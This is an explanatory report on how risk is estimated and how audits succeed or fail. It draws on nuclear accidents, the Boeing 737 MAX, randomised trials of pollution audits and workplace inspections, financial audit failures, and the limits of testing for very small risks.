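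The gap between the accident record and the risks that manufacturers calculate is even wider for new designs. The French company Areva claimed one core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for its European Pressurised Reactor, and the American company Westinghouse claimed one in about 2 million for its AP1000. Raju argues that the record rules out frequencies this low, even if reactors have become much safer over time. But all the accidents happened at reactors of older designs, so they are stronger evidence against the method of calculation than against any particular new reactor.

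The meltdown rate has very probably fallen. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted a model in which the risk changes steadily from year to year, and found a drop of about 11% a year, to roughly one meltdown in 31,000 reactor-years by 2011. That is close to the industry's calculated average for American plants, one in 50,000. Later experience also suggests a decline. The 2012 count of ten core-damage events had not risen by the end of 2021, after about 4,500 more reactor-years. At the old rate of one in 1,450, there would have been about three more.

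It is still uncertain how much safer reactors have become. Fukushima raised Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's estimate of accident risk by only 8% when they assumed a constant accident rate, but tenfold when they gave more weight to recent years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) finds that nuclear accidents are becoming less frequent but more severe, and gives an even chance of another event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

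### Accepted risks and unlisted failures

Some accidents would happen even if every operator met every target. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation worldwide. If each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, core damage would occur at one of them about every 24 years. Regulators who set such a target accept those accidents in exchange for the electricity. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly make the same kind of trade in aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. An accident alone therefore doesn't show that a regulator failed. Showing that requires an accident rate above the accepted one, or evidence that the operator skipped a precaution.

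Other accidents begin with a failure that nobody listed. To calculate the risk of a meltdown, engineers draw *fault trees*, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to one. They estimate how often each component fails and combine the figures. A sequence that is missing from the diagrams adds nothing to the calculated risk. Raju points out that this problem gets relatively worse as a plant improves. Once engineers have found and corrected the obvious sequences, most of the remaining risk comes from unlikely ones, which are the hardest to think of. The risk also depends on how often extreme earthquakes and tsunamis occur, which nobody knows precisely.

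Aircraft designers face a similar problem with electronics. The FAA considers it infeasible to examine every way each part of modern microcircuit equipment could fail. Designers may instead examine how each function could fail, which the agency admits is less certain. It suggests compensating with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every equipment failure leads to the dangerous outcome.

Hazards also change after a regulator approves a design. IATA reports that jamming of satellite navigation signals rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and false signals that mislead an aircraft about its position nearly tripled.

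### Common-cause failure

Designers usually protect against a dangerous failure by installing more than one safeguard, which works well if the safeguards fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several safeguards at once. For example, if an infusion pump's safety valve and alarm run on the same battery, a flat battery disables both.

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1 million. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a flood or the same mistake by a mechanic. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The plant is therefore about 50 times as likely to lose both pumps as it would be if all failures were independent.

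| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

Adding a third pump makes almost no difference. Reducing shared failures from 5% to 1% helps much more, and brings the risk for two pumps to about 1 in 91,000. This is why engineers buy safeguards from different manufacturers, put them in different places and give them separate power supplies.

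Early risk assessments often ignored the possibility that subsystems could fail together. According to Raju, General Electric calculated in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It estimated that each of a reactor's three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and it multiplied the three probabilities.

The FAA now warns designers that independence "may not exist in the practical sense". It expects them to examine equipment installed close together, where damage could spread from one part to another; to consider outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres; and to look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several components. Even so, the 5% in the example would be difficult to measure in a real plant, because shared failures are rare and the worst of them may never have happened before.

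### Drift, and hazards that nobody fixes

A plant can also become more dangerous while its official safety assessment stays the same. In 1997, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how this happens. Managers want to save money and staff want to save effort, and both see the savings immediately. They cannot see the safety margin shrinking, because most shortcuts do not cause an accident, and each one that succeeds makes the next look reasonable.

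Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that because those earlier flights came back safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Officials mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and approved the flights in them.

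Well-known hazards sometimes still kill people. IATA says that rigid obstacles near runways probably turned several survivable accidents into fatal ones, although international standards already require structures there to break easily. ICAO audits national aviation authorities and lists resolving known safety problems among their greatest weaknesses worldwide. Governments are also slow to learn from crashes. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations.

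### Diminishing returns in very safe systems

Airlines used to improve safety by studying crashes and removing their causes, but as crashes become rarer, they have less to study. IATA's figures still show progress, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. But it takes years of data to detect an improvement of this size, because chance strongly affects the annual figures. ICAO (2025) reported that the accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, and deaths from 72 to 296.

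Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, and in 2026 ICAO called this a significant achievement. The fall may reflect an improvement in safety, but it could also be chance. If the underlying average were seven in both years, a given year would have about a one-in-six chance of four or fewer fatal accidents, and about the same chance of ten or more. With so few accidents, an airline or regulator that introduces a new precaution can wait a long time to find out whether it worked.

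The safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that very safe systems reach a point where adding rules and equipment no longer helps. Staff have more procedures to follow and more devices to understand, and some of these create new ways to fail.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After studying Three Mile Island, the American sociologist Charles Perrow made the stronger claim, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. The second is *tight coupling*, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so it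 can keep functioning despite a timetabling error.

Perrow thought that better management could not solve this, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to investigate odd events and improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs them to follow central instructions immediately and without argument. He also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complex, so they can cause accidents as well as prevent them.

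Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power station. On a carrier, officers run routine work through a strict hierarchy, but when aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting something wrong on the deck. The crews train constantly, and commanders reward people who admit mistakes. So an organisation can switch between central control and local judgement, which Perrow had thought unworkable.

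Both sides have weaknesses. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell whether the habits they observed caused the safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons in 1993, expecting the evidence to support the Berkeley researchers, but he found a series of near-disasters that fitted Perrow's theory better. Perrow's theory is hard to test on a system that has not yet had an accident, however, because he offered no way to measure complexity or coupling. He also did not say how often to expect the accidents he considered inevitable.

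Airline accident rates are evidence against the more fatalistic reading of Perrow. According to IATA, airlines in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, while those in North Asia averaged 0.18. Africa's greater use of turboprops explains part of this fiftyfold difference, but the difference is still nearly fortyfold for jets alone. Equally complex aircraft, often the same models, have very different accident rates depending on who flies, maintains and regulates them. Perrow may be right that the rate never reaches zero, but how far above zero it stays depends largely on organisation.

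### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines are larger than those of earlier models and sit further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

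On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading. In response, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

FAA guidance in force when Boeing designed the aircraft already called for it to be able to land safely after any single failure (FAA, 1988). Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots for this, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds and switch off the motor that moves the tail. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating reduced the analysis required, because the FAA may accept engineering judgement and experience with similar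 systems for a major failure but calls for a very thorough assessment of a catastrophic one.

The sensor and the pilots were not independent safeguards. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off several cockpit warnings, including one for an imminent stall, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed before the first crash.

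Commercial pressure influenced these choices. Boeing was competing with a new version of the Airbus A320 and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training. Describing a new system prominently in the manual could have put that promise at risk. During development, Boeing also allowed MCAS to move the tail farther and to operate at lower speeds. Investigators later found that key FAA officials did not know the full extent of these changes.

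The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. It has done so in some form for decades because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. For the MAX, it eventually delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment too. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that delegation had created conflicts of interest and left the FAA without important information. Delegation does not explain the whole failure, because FAA engineers who shared Boeing's assumption about pilots could have approved the same design.

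In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS, even assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. If the fleet eventually had 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 30 million flight hours, a rate more than 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

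The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, after ordering airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. The decision looked less reckless over a few months than over 30 years, because a rate of one crash per 30 million hours implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in the next four months if 350 aircraft were in service. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed just over three months after the estimate. That crash suggests, but doesn't prove, that the true risk was far higher than estimated, probably because crews coped less well than the FAA had assumed.

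The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. Congress also told the agency to make manufacturers document more clearly the failure modes and how quickly pilots would respond to them. The FAA carried out that instruction in its 2024 guidance.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The operating reactors shut down as intended. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed power for cooling. Its diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site. Three reactor cores melted within three days.

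The plant had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them. Raju uses this to show what happens when an analyst assumes that failures are independent. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any year, a very pessimistic assumption, the probability that exactly 12 of the 13 would fail is 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 1 in 85 billion a year. The true probability was close to that of a large tsunami, because many of the generators and much of the electrical equipment they relied on were low in the buildings. The one generator that still supplied power used air for cooling instead of seawater, and it saved two other reactors on the site.

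The tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident was foreseeable. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, and the one that struck was more than twice as high. In 2008, the company's engineers had calculated that a wave of over 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for more research instead of building new defences, and the regulator did not insist on the defences. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed the close relationship between TEPCO and its regulators.

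The Onagawa nuclear plant supports the commission's view. It was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of similar height, but its owner had built it on higher ground because of past tsunamis on that coast. All three reactors shut down safely. Perrow's theory explains little of this difference, since the two plants used similar technology and differed mainly in a decision about where to build.

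Most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident came from the evacuation. According to Visualizing Energy, about 165,000 people had to leave their homes, and more than 2,200 of them died from causes such as stress, exhaustion, hospital closures and suicide. By 2018, the Japanese government had attributed one death, of a worker, to radiation. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the cost of the accident at $166 billion by 2015. The American safety objectives of 1986 take little account of such harm.

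## How much harm do audits prevent, and what do they miss?

Boeing and TEPCO both worked under regulators who could inspect them. Their disasters show that outside checks can fail, but not how often they succeed, because nobody records an accident that an inspector prevented. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can also mislead. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so the places they visit tend to be more dangerous than average. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. The most reliable studies avoid both problems by randomly assigning who gets which kind of check.

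### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. A plant that submits no audit can lose its electricity, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to practise. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about $480, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking them all.

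Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
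- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors and the engineers. The figures for the new rules are approximate because they are sums of the researchers' statistical estimates.

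| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings | Excess passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Under the old rules, auditors' errors had been at least partly deliberate. For airborne particles, they reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found only 19% of plants there. A reading in that band let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

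Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution when its fee did not come from the plant. So the improvement did not depend on more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

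The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

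The comparison plants also had to submit audits, so the trial measured the benefit of good auditing over bad auditing, not over no auditing. The researchers tentatively estimated that benefit at $7,300 per plant, compared with a cost of $1,300.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Relative to the uninspected businesses, injuries at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment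 or a firm's chances of survival.

The study used insurance claims to count injuries because employers' own injury logs can mislead. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even when actual injuries don't.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the study was like a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review rated the evidence as "moderate". The regulator had picked the inspected businesses by lottery, but the researchers could not find out which other businesses had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The rating is fair, though the lottery still removes the most serious problem, which is that inspectors usually pick the more dangerous businesses.

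The same researchers later studied a federal programme covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, where they knew which workplaces had been in the draw for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the selected workplaces and visited 24% of the others within the next three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%.

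An effect of a few percent can still be good value. A federal inspection cost the government about $3,400. Arnold Ventures puts the more conservative estimate at 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, or about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

These results may not apply directly to audits, because a government inspector can fine an employer or order repairs and a private auditor usually cannot. But the studies also leave out one likely benefit of inspections, which is that an employer who fears one may make the workplace safer before anyone visits. Levine notes that his method cannot measure this.

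### Accredited hospitals

To qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, American hospitals can either pay a private body such as the Joint Commission to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 state-inspected ones, using the records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 and over.

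Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, and 10.6% after admission to a state-inspected one. The difference, four deaths per 1,000 patients, did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. The death rate for surgical patients was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to return within a month (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients gave the state-inspected hospitals slightly better ratings.

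Accreditation therefore added little, if anything, to what state inspection achieved. The study cannot show what would happen with neither accreditation nor state inspection. Hospitals also choose between the two, and the state-inspected ones are more often small and rural, so even the small differences may have other causes.

Research from other settings is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found none, and no study found overall harm. Some of the favourable studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied closely with the standards than at hospitals that did not. But a well-run hospital is likely to be good at both meeting standards and keeping patients alive, so this is weak evidence that accreditation saves lives.

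### How often company audits fall short

Financial auditing is unusual in that a public body checks the auditors' work and publishes the results. Each year the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, re-examines a selection of company audits. Its most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

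| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

In the 2025 figures, about 39 of the six firms' 312 audits were deficient, or one in eight. Smaller firms have done worse. Across all firms, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The PCAOB also inspects the auditors of brokerages, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the brokerage audits it selected in 2025 were deficient.

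A deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits led the company to correct its published accounts. The rates also do not describe audits in general, because the PCAOB mostly selects audits it considers risky.

A deficiency means that the auditor's opinion provided less assurance than it appeared to. In audit risk model terms, detection risk was higher than the auditor claimed. The small number of corrections is only partly reassuring, because a company corrects an error only after somebody finds it, and the auditor who skipped the work was one of the people best placed to find it.

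Audits may also have improved less than the 2025 figures suggest. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on the figures. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) would have had a combined rate of 14% to 17%, but the PCAOB reported 8%. So large a fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, before the reports came out, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The new board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

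The blog acknowledges that this is speculation. The law keeps the relevant documents confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from the deficiency rate alone whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

### Payment by the auditee

The trials in Gujarat and the United States measured common harms. Researchers can detect a 9% fall in injuries because thousands of workers are injured every year, but they could not run a similar trial on dam collapses, which are too rare. The best evidence on rare disasters is the record of audits that went wrong.

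On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the subsidiary to do so.

Engineers describe the stability of a dam by its *factor of safety*, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of sudden failure that later occurred, although experts Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy calculated a similarly low factor and was unwilling to accept it. One of TÜV SÜD's engineers told police he had felt pressure from Vale to sign. TÜV SÜD has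 denied liability for the disaster.

Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up their readings, whereas TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho did the calculation and recorded the alarming result. Their client, Vale, had its influence at the last step, when the engineers had to decide whether a safety factor of 1.09 was good enough. Checking the measurements would not have exposed this problem. Someone independent of Vale would have had to set the minimum factor in advance or review the decision to sign.

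Payment can influence even an auditor who isn't corrupt, because a company that can choose its auditor will tend to prefer one who resolves doubtful points in its favour, and auditors know this. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. In all the markets they knew of, the auditee hired the auditor directly.

### Documents that differ from reality

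Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the country's main share index. EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, around a quarter of the assets on its balance sheet, probably did not exist.

The money was supposedly in bank accounts that trustees managed for Wirecard, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. Instead, EY accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. When EY contacted the two Philippine banks in 2020, they replied that the documents in their names were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer.

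EY called the affair an elaborate fraud that even a very thorough audit might not have uncovered. That defence is weak for the missing cash, because confirming a balance with the bank is one of the most routine steps in an audit. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

An auditor who works mainly from documents can miss differences between what a company has written down and what it does. In extreme cases, the documents are forged. More often, staff have stopped following a sensible written procedure because it is slow. The documents can look in order in both cases, so the auditor has to get evidence that the company does not control, for example by writing to the bank, repeating a measurement or watching people work.

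### Sampling and narrow scope

Auditors check only a sample, so they can easily miss an occasional problem. Suppose a factory saves money by switching off its filters on 30 days a year. An auditor who arrives unannounced on three random days has about a 23% chance of seeing the filters off at least once. If the factory knows the dates in advance, it can keep the filters on for those visits. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits beforehand under both the old and the new rules.

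Inspectors can prevent more injuries with the same effort if they choose workplaces more carefully. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where a federal inspection would prevent the most injuries, and calculated that the programme could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those workplaces. This is an estimate from past data, and nobody has yet confirmed it by inspecting the workplaces the method would choose.

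A larger sample does not help if the problem is outside the audit's scope. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat trial submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were not submitting audits, which would make the reports misleading even if every auditor were honest.

An audit's scope can also be too narrow within a single organisation. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a sound finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might test the AI system that a company sells to the public and correctly find it safe, while the company's own staff use a more capable system with fewer safeguards. It would be an abstraction error to conclude from that test that the company as a whole was safe.

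### Findings that nobody acts on

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a *door plug* blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The plug fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets nearby, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Nobody had recorded that the plug was opened, so Boeing's quality inspectors did not know to check it.

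The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production of the 737 MAX at Boeing and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks and Spirit failed 7 of 13. At Spirit, the auditors saw mechanics test a door seal with a hotel key card. Boeing's 33 failures show that departures from approved procedures were common at a company the FAA had overseen for decades. They do not mean that 37% of the aircraft were unsafe, since each check concerned one part of the production process.

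Some of the problems were already known. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, reported in 2025 that Boeing's staff had repeatedly broken company rules for recording the removal of parts. Boeing had tried to correct this for years without success. The board blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits and enforcement had not ensured that Boeing dealt with the recurring problem.

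The FAA followed up the 2024 audit more forcefully. It gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. It had already capped production of the aircraft at 38 a month, and it did not raise the cap until October 2025. Boeing had a large backlog of orders, so every month under the cap cost it money. The company had faced no such pressure after earlier findings about missing records.

### Which defects better design can repair

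The strongest evidence for any reform comes from Gujarat, where four changes to how auditors were chosen, paid and checked removed most of the false passes. The researchers tested the changes together because they had too few plants to test them separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If plants chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

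Some separate evidence supports paying auditors according to their accuracy. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels at plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. However, the bonus began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Gujarat made part of the package permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines have the state assign auditors at random and double-check their work. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink if the people rechecking audits start colluding with the auditors.

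Assigning auditors at random would be harder where each audit requires months of learning about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, for example in finance. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they all measured the same short list of pollutants with standard equipment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on how to pay AI auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit, and for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

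The Gujarat rechecks also support gathering evidence independently of the auditee, which EY failed to do at Wirecard. But they worked because a second engineer could measure the same plant's smoke a few days later and expect a similar reading. Rechecking would help less with a judgement such as whether a company's managers take safety seriously, because two honest auditors might disagree.

No comparable trial has shown how to fix an audit scope that is too narrow or how to get someone to act on the findings. The Gujarat trial suggests that better auditing alone is not enough to prompt action. Under the new rules, the regulator received much more accurate reports about plants slightly over the limit, but it rarely punished those plants severely, and they kept polluting about as much as before.

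## How small a risk can evidence demonstrate?

A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is harder to check than a pollution reading, which engineers in Gujarat could check by measuring the same smoke again a week or two later. A system that meets the limit and one that fails a hundred times as often would probably both go years of testing without a failure. How much an auditor can conclude from a clean test record depends on how long the test ran, and no affordable test is long enough to demonstrate a very small risk.

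### The rule of three

Suppose the valve on an infusion pump closes in all of 1,000 bench tests. It might still stick occasionally. If it stuck once in every 2,000 uses on average, it would have about a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it stuck once in every 100 uses, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the highest failure rate that would still give the valve a 5% chance of a clean record:

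1. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For the valve, that is 3 in 1,000. An auditor who uses such bounds will set them below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

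The same rule gives the length of test needed to support a claim.

| Claim | Failure-free experience needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| A valve sticks at most once in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | About 3.5 days, at one test every 10 seconds |
| A reactor core melts at most once in 10,000 years | 30,000 reactor-years | About 72 years for the world's 415 reactors |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 39 years for all the world's airlines |

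The airline figure assumes 77 million flight hours a year, the estimate for 2025. All these figures are minimums. A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the aircraft system would need 4.7 billion test hours. The rule also assumes that test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the design during the test.

### Why testing cannot establish very reliable software

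Software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than from wear as a pump or sensor does, and every copy contains the same mistake. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined whether testing could show that software meets an aviation requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

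Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how software would improve as programmers fixed its bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. Even if the improvement continued at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

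Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe tests of a military-style command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

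Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a wrong vote in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100.

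The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. This is a common-cause failure caused by the difficulty of the problem. Using several versions still improves reliability, but measuring how often they fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

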